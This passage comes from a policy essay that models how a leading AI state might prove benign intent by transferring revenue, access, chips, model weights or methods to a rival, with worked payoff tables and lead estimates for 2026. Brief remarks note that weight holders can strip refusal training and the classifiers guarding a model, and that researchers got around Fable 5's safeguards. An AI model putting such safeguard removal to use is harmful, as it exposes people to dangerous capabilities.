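| Benign | −15 | −5 |

The benign leader makes the transfer and the hegemony-seeking one refuses, so the rival can tell them apart. Opposition would have cut the chance of dominance by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. The transfer must exceed that cut by 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1, so it must cut the chance by 0.3. It cuts the chance by 0.4, which is 0.1 more than required.

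Here the hegemony-seeking leader accepts opposition even though it has no special dread of leaving an advantage unused. It still has a fair chance of winning the struggle, whereas in Patell and Guest's exception it chose a war that it knew would end its bid for dominance.

Now suppose opposition is certain to succeed, so that q is 1, and everything else stays the same. A hegemony-seeking leader that refuses the transfer gets only the loss from opposition, −15, while one that makes the transfer still gets 5. The hegemony-seeking leader therefore copies the benign one, as it would in Patell and Guest's game. With these numbers, it already starts to copy once q rises above 0.6.

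If the loss from the transfer, s, rises from 5 to 20 and the other numbers keep their original values, a benign leader would lose 20 by making the transfer and only 15 by facing opposition, so it refuses. The hegemony-seeking leader also refuses, because it would get −10 with the transfer and 15 without it. A government might be in this position, however peaceful it was, if it feared that terrorists would get its technology through its rival or if it worried about a third power.

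A smaller increase in the cost can help. Suppose a less generous transfer leaves the leader a 0.25 chance of dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader then gets 25 − 5 = 20 by making the transfer, which is better than the 15 it would get under opposition, so it will make the transfer to appear benign. But if the leader also gives up something worth 7 to it, perhaps by paying for the rival's data centres without any return, the total cost rises to 12. The hegemony-seeking leader would then get 13 and refuses, while the benign leader still prefers losing 12 to losing 15. A sunk cost that could never separate the types on its own can therefore make up for a transfer that falls slightly short. But once the transfer leaves a chance of dominance above 0.3, which is what a hegemony-seeking leader would have under opposition, no extra payment that a benign leader would accept is large enough to separate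 the types.

The leader acts on its own estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong. If the true q is 0.4 but a hegemony-seeking leader believes it is 0.7, the leader expects to get 0 by refusing and 5 by making the transfer, so it will fake. The rival would therefore have to know what the leader believes about the rival's ability to sabotage it, which is hard to find out. The other quantities are at least as hard to estimate. Both p0 and p1 depend on how many months ahead the leader is and how many of those months it gives up, and p1 may stay close to p0 if the leader can later withdraw what it gave. The condition also makes the simplifying assumption that a benign leader places no value on dominance.

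### When the rival would really oppose

So far the rival has opposed every leader that refused. It would do so in practice only if opposition were worth the trouble. Let L be what the rival would lose if the leader dominated it, and k what opposition costs the rival. After a refusal in the separating case, the rival is sure that it faces a hegemony-seeking leader. Opposition lowers the chance of domination by q·p0, so the rival opposes if

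q·p0·L ≥ k.

In the base case q·p0 is 0.2, so the rival opposes the leader only if its loss from domination, L, is at least five times its loss from opposing, k. If L is 100, the rival opposes when k is 10 but not when k is 30. Without opposition, a benign leader gets 0 by refusing the transfer and −5 by making it, so it keeps its technology. The hegemony-seeking leader does too, so the transfer no longer separates them.

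How easily real opposition passes this test depends on what the rival would do. Patell and Guest think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to remove a threat to its survival, so L could be enormous. But bombing a nuclear power's data centres could make k nearly as large. k is much smaller for trade restrictions and theft, so a threat to use them is easier to believe.

When nobody expects leaders to make transfers, a benign leader has no reason to make one unless its rival is already suspicious enough to oppose it. The rival learns nothing from a refusal, so it relies on its prior belief about the leader. If it thinks there is a chance u that the leader is hegemony-seeking, it opposes the leader only when u·q·p0·L is at least k. With L at 100, k at 10 and base-case values for everything else, u must be at least one half, so a rival that puts the chance at 30% would leave the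 leader alone.

The same numbers therefore allow two stable outcomes. In the first, benign leaders make transfers, and others take a refusal as a sign that a leader seeks hegemony. In the second, nobody makes a transfer, and nobody is suspected for not making one. A benign leader that has some trust does better in the second, where it loses nothing, than in the first, where it has to give up 5 to avoid suspicion. It may therefore have good reason to keep transfers from becoming expected.

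If the rival has little trust in the leader, however, an unexpected transfer could change its mind. A rival that sees a 70% chance of hegemony-seeking opposes the leader by default, and a benign leader loses 15. A hegemony-seeking leader gets 15 by refusing the transfer and at most 5 by making it, so the rival can infer that only a benign leader had anything to gain from a transfer. This works only if the rival knows the payoffs roughly and is willing to reason this way.

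A transfer can also prevent opposition without revealing the leader's type. Suppose opposition always works and the rival thinks the two types equally likely. Both types now make the transfer, so the rival learns nothing about its leader. But the transfer weakens the leader, which cuts the chance that it will dominate the rival, if the rival does nothing, from 25% to 5%. Preventing a 5% chance of losing 100 is worth only 5, and opposition costs 10, so the rival does not oppose the leader. The sunk cost in Patell and Guest's model does not have this effect, because a hegemony-seeking leader that incurs it is exactly as dangerous as before.

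### Too little opposition and too much

Opposition gives benign and hegemony-seeking leaders the same reason to make the transfer. If opposition is weak, the benign leader may not make it, and if opposition is strong, both types do. The table shows this for three levels of opposition, again with invented numbers. At every level, a benign leader gets −5 from the transfer and a hegemony-seeking leader gets 5.

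| Opposition | q | c | Benign leader gets by refusing | Hegemony-seeking leader gets by refusing | Who makes the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild trade restrictions | 0.1 | 4 | −4 | 41 | Nobody |
| Sustained sabotage | 0.4 | 15 | −15 | 15 | Benign leaders only |
| Preventive war | 0.9 | 60 | −60 | −55 | Both types |

A rival that wanted only to learn the leader's type would choose opposition that hurts the leader without doing much to stop its AI programme. If the opposition had no effect on the programme (q = 0) and the other numbers kept their base-case values, the types would separate for any c between 5 and 45. At q = 0.4, the range shrinks to between 5 and 25. But the rival has no reason to carry out measures that do nothing for its own safety, so a threat to impose them would not be believable. With L at 100 and k at 10, the rival opposes only if q is at least 0.2, and a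 hegemony-seeking leader refuses only if q is at most 0.6, so the types separate between those limits. If k rose above 30, the lower limit would exceed the upper one, and no level of opposition would separate the types.

To separate the types, the leader must hand over something the rival could not easily have stolen. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If the rival could respond to a refusal by stealing the weights it was denied, the theft would damage the leader's chance of dominance about as much as the gift would, so a hegemony-seeking leader would have little reason to refuse.

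Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on very effective opposition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses mutually assured AI malfunction, a scheme in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to derail any project that aims at it. They could derail a project with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes. If such threats were reliable, q would be close to 1. The scheme might well keep the peace, but a transfer made under it would be poor evidence of good intentions, because a hegemony-seeking leader would be just as eager as a benign one to avoid the sabotage.

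Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that the scheme could break down. AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage less and less feasible, and if AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes. That would remove the middle row of the table. The rival could still restrict trade, which might not persuade a benign leader to give anything away, or it could threaten war. Both types of leader would have reason to make the transfer if they took that threat seriously, and neither would if they did not.

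## The size of the lead and how much of it is given away

How much a hegemony-seeking leader gives up in a transfer depends on how far ahead it was before and how far ahead it remains afterward. It gives up little if its lead was short, or if its lead was long enough that it can hand over a great deal and still expect to dominate.

### Counting the lead in months

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lead adds 0.05 to the leader's chance of a decisive advantage. The base-case leader, whose chance was 0.5, is then ten months ahead. Let M be its lead in months, and K the number of those months it keeps after the transfer.

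If a hegemony-seeking leader refuses the transfer, opposition leaves it with 0.6 of its original chance and costs it 15. With dominance worth 100, that comes to 3M − 15. If it makes the transfer, it gets 5K − 5. It therefore refuses when

K ≤ 0.6M − 2.

A benign leader that is ten months ahead can distinguish itself from a hegemony-seeking one only by giving away enough capability to cut its lead to four months or less. If it kept a five-month lead, a hegemony-seeking leader would make the same transfer.

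A leader with a lead of about 3.3 months must give away all of it to show that it is benign. With a smaller lead, even sharing everything doesn't separate the two types, because a hegemony-seeking leader would do the same. For example, a hegemony-seeking leader three months ahead has a 0.15 chance of dominance, which opposition would cut to 0.09. If it refuses to share, the reduced chance is worth 9 and opposition subtracts 15, leaving a payoff of −6. Giving away its whole lead leaves a payoff of −5, so it would rather give up its small chance of dominance than face opposition.

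The rival must also be willing to oppose a leader that refuses. If, as before, the rival would lose 100 if dominated and 10 by opposing the leader, it won't oppose even a known hegemony-seeker until the lead reaches five months, so the actual minimum lead is five months.

A leader with a longer lead must give away more months but a smaller share of its lead: at least four months out of five, six out of ten, or ten out of twenty. So far the transfer has cost any leader a flat 5 in security and income, but a bigger gift would probably cost more. If each month given away cost 2, a benign leader would rather face the opposition than give up more than 7.5 months. With a ten-month lead, it could still separate itself from a hegemony-seeking leader by keeping between 2.5 and 5 months. With a lead of more than about 19 months, it could not separate itself with any gift it would be willing to make.

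The harm from transferring capability might also jump as the rival draws level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A benign leader that closed the gap completely might therefore cause the recklessness it most wanted to avoid.

### How much each month is worth

The figure of 0.05 a month matters as much as the number of months. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race more decisive when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory, and they find that such races are usually more dangerous. But a leader also gives up more by sharing a short lead in a decisive race. If each month added 0.1, a leader less than two months ahead could separate itself by sharing everything, but it would need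 a lead of more than eight months if each month added only 0.02.

There is also no particular reason to expect every month of a lead to count equally. Suppose a leader is ten months ahead, has a 0.5 chance of dominance, and must bring that chance down to 0.2 to separate itself from a hegemony-seeking power. If the first six months of the lead added nothing to that chance and it then rose steadily, the leader could do this by giving up about two and a half months. If instead its AI would improve itself so quickly that a two-month lead was enough for the full 0.5, the leader would have to give up more than nine of its ten months. People who expect explosive self-improvement will therefore probably be hard to reassure unless the leader gives up nearly all of its lead.

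K should also be the lead that the leader expects to have by the time it could use that lead, because transferred weights lose value as the leader builds better models.

### When a longer lead weakens the opposition

A leader that is further ahead is probably harder to stop. Suppose q, the chance that opposition stops the leader, falls by 0.02 with each month of lead and is 0.4 at ten months.

| Lead in months | Most the leader can keep if q stays at 0.4 | q if it falls with the lead | Most the leader can keep then |
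|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot separate | 0.54 | Cannot separate |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.30 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 14 |

Leaders with long leads can now keep more. A hegemony-seeking leader twenty months ahead thinks it has a good chance against the opposition, so it refuses even a fairly small transfer. A benign leader can therefore distinguish itself by giving away six months of its lead instead of ten. The effect is reversed for short leads, and the minimum lead rises from 3.3 months to about 4.1.

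This works only while the rival still opposes the leader. With the numbers above, the rival stops opposing once the lead passes 25 months, because its opposition then has less than a one in ten chance of working. A benign leader may become unwilling to make the transfer even earlier, if a longer lead also means the rival's opposition would harm it less than the transfer would.

### Sharing that keeps the gap constant

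A leader can also share technology without reducing its lead at all. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race in return.

The game has two states, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed probability of producing a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states. Each new discovery by the state in front has a fixed chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI". In every period after that breakthrough, the state that made it gains something and the other loses something.

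Ordinary discoveries are valuable along the way. The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while the leader gets the whole benefit of any discovery only it has. At the end of each period, the leader can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

Without a bargain, both states may race until one wins, or the laggard may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI, for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently.

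Under this arrangement, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because the laggard uses only designs that the leader has already tested.

Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research succeeds 40% of the time, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and losing the race is four times as bad per period as winning is good. If the gap is two discoveries, both states keep to the bargain. If it is one, the laggard races because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more, the leader is likely enough to win a race that it keeps its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

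The gap doesn't always have to be in the middle. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind gives up on research without any bargain. If failures do enough damage, the leader will share even with a laggard that has almost no hope of catching up, to keep it from causing accidents.

Lowering the stakes can stop the leader from sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from four to one and leave everything else unchanged, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would never offer it, because it no longer fears losing enough to make sharing worthwhile.

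Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works in some cases but fails in others. If the leader only pays, its lead grows until the laggard is so far behind that the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that sees this coming will race now, while it still can. By sharing discoveries, the leader keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

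In one extension of the model, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. After a run of bad luck, the leader may reach a scheduled date with no discovery that the laggard lacks. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the bargain collapses. Stafford and Trager still find some conditions under which both states would agree to the schedule.

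The laggard learns nothing about the leader's type from the bargain, however well it works. The states in the model have no hidden types, and adding them would not help much. A leader that keeps the gap constant keeps its whole lead, so K equals M and cannot be as low as 0.6M − 2. The leader's chance of dominance even rises, because the laggard has agreed not to compete. In Stafford and Trager's results, the leader will also share with a more distant laggard when more depends on winning. A leader that badly wants to come first is therefore more willing to take the deal, whereas a costly signal requires it to be less willing.

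The laggard may need to know the leader's type before it can accept the deal. In the model, the laggard knows how bad losing the race would be. A real government would have to guess, and its guess would depend on whether it expected the winner to dominate it. A government that expected domination might race at a gap where a more trusting one would accept the deal.

### How far ahead the United States is in late 2026

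Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability index. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index.

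The two figures for the open-weight gap, four months and 8 points, are less consistent than they seem. Epoch AI measures the frontier's long-run pace at 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The frontier has presumably been advancing faster than this trend. A rival could reasonably put the gap at four months or seven, depending on how fast it expected progress to be.

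In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the score of each major open-weight model and looked up when a public closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score in early September. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the same transfer could seem to give away more or less of the lead depending on when the lag is measured.

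Some American companies have no clear lead. In October 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If the United States had offered China the weights of GPT-6 Astra that month, it would have given up much less than the model's name might suggest.

Government testers have found longer gaps. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI (2026) later judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. This implies a lag of roughly six months.

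Estimates of the lead may disagree partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. If so, public scores make the lead look shorter than it is.

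The gap also depends on the skill. Estimates are somewhat longer for cyber capability, which probably matters more than most skills for dominating a rival. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

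Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how misleading an overall score can be. By Raschka's measure, it was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by British and American officials, found that it fell well short of the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of these into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none of them.

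So a rival could reasonably estimate the American lead at either three months or eight. In the illustration above, a leader three months ahead can't separate itself from a hegemony-seeking one however much it shares, while a leader eight months ahead can if it keeps no more than 2.8 months of that lead. Those thresholds come from made-up numbers, but the same spread in the estimates would affect any real calculation.

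### What the leader has not released

All of these measurements use models that developers had released or were about to release, but American companies have better ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, though Mills doesn't estimate the gap in months. Some public evidence of the gap comes from an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

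A decisive advantage would presumably come from the best system a country has, whether or not anyone can buy it. The rival should therefore measure the lead as the gap between the leader's best internal model and its own, though it can only guess how capable the leader's model is.

This matters a lot if the leader offers its best public model. Say that model is P months ahead of the rival's best, and the leader has another H months in reserve. After the transfer it still has those H months. Putting this into the earlier condition gives

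H ≤ 1.5P − 5.

A leader with a six-month public lead can prove it is benign by handing over its best public model only if its hidden lead is no more than four months. If the public lead is three months, handing over the model cannot prove this, even if the leader is hiding nothing.

The rival's ignorance makes this worse. Suppose again that the public lead is six months, and compare two hegemony-seeking leaders. The first has two months in reserve. It gets 9 by refusing the transfer and 5 by making it, so it refuses. The second has eight months in reserve. It gets 27 by refusing and 35 by making the transfer, so it hands over its public model and waits. The leader with the larger reserve is more dangerous to the rival, but it is the one that makes the transfer, and the rival can't distinguish that transfer from a benign leader's.

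The hidden part of the lead may grow. Mills reports a debate among employees and researchers about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. If American companies did this for safety reasons, Chinese models would catch up with the public American ones and the measured lead would disappear, though the real lead might be growing. Chinese officials who relied on the usual rankings would then not know how much an American transfer was worth, and they might assume the worst about the United States because it had stopped releasing its best models.

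### Open weights from a state that is behind

Chinese companies already publish the weights of very capable models, but this is weak evidence that China is a benign power, because a state that is behind has little dominance to give up.

Suppose a hegemony-seeking state that trails the leader has a 4% chance of eventually getting a decisive advantage, and that publishing its model weights cuts this to 2%. If it values dominance at 100, publishing lowers its expected payoff by 2. If publishing also brings customers and influence that it values at 5, it will publish even without any threat of opposition, and so will a benign state.

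Many Americans think China publishes weights entirely for what it gains. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States has bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The committee is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese motives, and Moonshot may simply want users. But whatever the motive, a customer in a third country can see that China can profit from publishing weights.

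Publication also gives the United States very little that it lacks, so it hardly counts as a transfer to the United States under the definition used here, though it is a transfer to countries with no frontier developers of their own. China may well be a leader relative to those countries, but they can't learn much about what it would do with a decisive advantage while American companies keep it from having one.

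American open-weight releases have the same weakness, because China already had a better model. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 and scored lower than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka used. The weakness also applies to releasing any American capability that would have leaked to China anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

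Chinese releases would be more informative about whether China seeks hegemony if a Chinese company's best models surpassed all American models, including unreleased ones, and the company kept publishing their weights. The government would then be allowing the company to give away a lead that a hegemony-seeking state would want to keep.

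## Giving away weights compared with granting access

A leader lowers its chance of dominance only by giving away capability it can't take back in time. A hegemony-seeking leader would choose when to attack or make demands, and it could cut off the rival's access first. So p1, the chance of dominance that remains after a transfer, depends on the capability the rival would still have once the leader turned hostile.

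### From shared revenue to shared staff

Money is the easiest thing to stop giving. A rival that receives a share of the leader's AI revenue keeps what it has already been paid, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that recipients can spend cash on anything, including AI. A benign leader that shares revenue loses little besides the money, but a hostile leader would stop paying. Promises of future money also have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors.

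A rival with supervised access loses the model as soon as the leader closes the connection, and keeps only the work it has already done with it, such as research results, new code and repaired software. A benign leader gives up very little by granting this access, because it can watch for misuse and stop at any time. The leader may even gain from the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A state that hosted a rival's scientists on its machines could likewise learn a lot about their work. If the rival came to rely on the access and let its own programme lapse, the leader's chance of dominance could rise.

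Chips in the rival's own data centres keep working after relations break down. The rival can train and run its own models on them, although a hostile leader could withhold replacements and software updates. A cloud computing provider can adjust or withdraw access as it likes. A leader could also sell chips with built-in limits on their use, which would make the sale more like supervised access, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. A benign leader's own developers lose the use of every chip it sends abroad, and the rival may use those chips for weapons research.

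Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. A leader that gave weights privately to a rival government would also be unable to take them back or control their use. The rival could run the model for as long as it had suitable chips, unless it feared a hidden backdoor.

A benign leader gives up much more by sharing a model's weights than by granting access to it, because whoever holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model. Part of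 Fable 5's protection comes from separate, smaller AI systems that check each request and block the dangerous ones. A rival with the weights could leave those systems out, so a leader that gave away Fable 5's weights would probably be giving away something close to Mythos 5.

The rival gains most if the leader also shares its training methods and lets the two countries' researchers work together. The rival can then build the next model itself, and no government can take back what its researchers have learned. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. Its main example in AI software is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015,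 a team there also introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. A benign leader gives up the most in this kind of transfer, because training methods are what its companies most want to protect.

The table illustrates these differences with invented numbers. As in the worked case, dominance is worth 100 to a hegemony-seeking leader, which has a 0.5 chance of achieving it without a transfer. A leader that refuses any transfer faces opposition, which leaves a hegemony-seeking leader with a payoff of 15 and a benign one with −15.

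| Transfer | p1 | s | Hegemony-seeking leader gets | Benign leader gets | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 0.50 | 5 | 45 | −5 | Both types |
| Supervised access | 0.40 | 2 | 38 | −2 | Both types |
| Chips on the rival's soil | 0.30 | 6 | 24 | −6 | Both types |
| Weights | 0.20 | 8 | 12 | −8 | Benign leaders only |
| Weights, methods and staff | 0.05 | 12 | −7 | −12 | Benign leaders only |

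A hegemony-seeking leader gets 38 by granting access and 15 by refusing, so it grants access and looks benign. It would do so however much it valued dominance. The transfer condition requires V × [(1 − q)·p0 − p1] to be at least c − s, which is 13 here. The bracket is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so no positive V makes the product reach 13. A leader that valued dominance at 1,000, for example, would get 398 by granting access and 285 by refusing.

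Access could separate the types only if the rival turned it into something lasting before the leader cut it off. With these numbers, p1 would have to fall to 0.17 or below. A rival might achieve part of that reduction by using the model to find and fix flaws in its military networks, because the repairs would survive the end of the access. It might also use the model to speed up its own AI research. But the model runs on the leader's machines, so the leader can see what the rival is doing with it, and a hegemony-seeking leader would end the access, or quietly limit it, before p1 fell that low.

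### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models, even for allies. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department was requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person.

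The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended to foreign staff at American companies and network defenders in partner countries.

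Americans also got access back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. All of them were American. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones.

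The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not out of hostility to its allies. The episode is strong evidence that a state can withdraw access within hours, but it is not evidence that the United States seeks hegemony. It also makes future withdrawals harder to interpret, because a benign government may cut access over a safety scare and a hegemony-seeking one could use such a scare as cover.

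Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that several European governments had just joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains when they found that Washington would treat them as trusted partners only in some cases. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* describes the cut-off as strengthening foreign governments' ambitions to control their own AI. A rival using American models would have even more reason than an ally to keep its own programme going. Doing so would protect the rival against a sudden cut-off, but it would also mean that access had not reassured it.

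American policy at the time was the reverse of what the ranking by reversibility might suggest. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. It would let a rival have hardware that it could not easily take back, while denying allies a service that it could switch off. The chip policy may not have been meant as restraint, since chip sales also bring in money. As of October 2026, nobody outside the government could say whether its new, unpublished rules for advanced models would stop companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

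### How quickly weights lose their value

A rival can keep a set of weights forever, but the leader regains its advantage as it builds better models. Suppose the rival's own programme stays ten months behind the leader's. The rival draws level on the day it receives the weights, but it hasn't learned how to build such a model, and the leader is already working on the next one. After four months, the leader is four months ahead of the model it gave away. After ten months, the rival would have built an equally good model without help, and the leader is ten months ahead again.

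In the table, handing over the weights lowers p1, the chance of dominance, to 0.20, assuming the leader can use its advantage four months later. If it had to wait six months, p1 would be 0.30, and a hegemony-seeking leader would get 22 by handing over the weights, more than the 15 it would get by refusing. With these numbers, handing over the weights separates the types only if the opportunity to dominate comes within about four and a half months. Both the leader and the rival therefore have to judge p1 at the time when the leader would be tempted to use its advantage, rather than on the day of the handover.

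This is a pessimistic picture of how much the rival gains. A strong model can write code, suggest experiments and produce training data, which would all speed up the rival's own programme. If the leader also shares its methods and staff, the rival can follow much more closely. If the lead then regrows at a quarter of the speed, as in the last row of the table, the transfer separates the types for almost 22 months.

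Evidence on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how developers train and run models, supports the idea that a leader can rebuild its lead quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that such progress makes AI development about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, six months after the handover, the leader could do with the same chips what would have taken almost two and a half times as many at the handover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If so, the leader's most valuable asset is its knowledge of how to train models, which it keeps when it gives away weights.

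But the rival would make some of the same discoveries itself and learn others from published papers or espionage. Only the part that the leader keeps secret widens its lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, which suggests that this part is smaller than the sixfold figure implies.

The rival's supply of chips limits what it can do with either weights or methods. Dennis and colleagues note that people who download a model for free may still need considerable computing power to run it. If the leader could run twenty copies of a model for every one the rival could run, giving the rival the weights would not make the two equal. Dennis and colleagues also think published training methods have had limited practical effect, because few organisations have the chips and data to use them. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.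 A rival with plenty of chips would therefore gain far more from the transfers in the last two rows of the table than one with few, and a leader that offered weights while restricting chip exports would be giving up less than it seemed.

A leader that gave a rival its model weights could keep them up to date by promising to hand over each new model as soon as it was ready. It could break that promise as easily as it could cut off access, but the rival would fall behind more slowly. The rival would notice the first missed delivery while it still had a model nearly as good as the leader's, and it could resume its opposition before the leader rebuilt its lead. A rival with only access would get no warning before it lost the model. The arrangement would work only if the leader delivered its best internal models, which the rival would find hard to check.

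### When the government changes

Even a leader that has proved it is benign may not stay that way. Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can accept. Let d be the chance that a benign leader has become aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. As before, L is the rival's loss from domination and k is its cost of opposing the leader, here through preventive war. In their model, the leader is certain to reach decisive advantage if the rival holds back, so holding back costs the rival d × L on average. It therefore refrains only if

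d ≤ k/L.

If the rival would lose 100 from domination and 10 from acting now, it can accept at most a 10% chance of being dominated. That limit is low for a technology that may take several years to mature. Two changes of government, each with a 6% chance of bringing an aggressive leader to power, would together produce a chance of about 12%.

The rival can accept a higher risk that the leader turns aggressive if the leader might never reach a decisive advantage, or if opposition might not stop it. In the worked case, opposition succeeds 40% of the time, so the rival refrains from opposing the leader if d × 0.4 × p1 × 100 is at most 10, where d is the leader's chance of dominance and p1 is the chance that it turns aggressive. Without a transfer, d is 0.5, and the rival can accept a p1 of up to 50%. With supervised access, it can accept up to about 63%. If giving away weights has lowered d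 to 0.20, opposition isn't worthwhile even when the rival is sure that the leader has turned aggressive.

An irreversible transfer therefore constrains the leader's successors, who inherit the smaller lead even if they disagree with the decision. But giving away weights alone would constrain them only briefly. If the lead regrew fully in ten months, weights that an American president gave away in the first year of a term would make no difference to the next president. Even if the leader had also shared methods and staff, and the lead regrew at a quarter of the speed, regaining the full ten-month lead would take forty months, which is still less than one presidential term.

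One advantage of supervised access seems to be that each government has to decide whether to continue it. Patell and Guest make a similar point about diplomacy, which can renew an assurance as the people in power change. But a hegemony-seeking government would also continue the access until it was ready to act, so the rival learns little from continued access. The events of June 2026 also show that access can disappear and return within three weeks under the same president.

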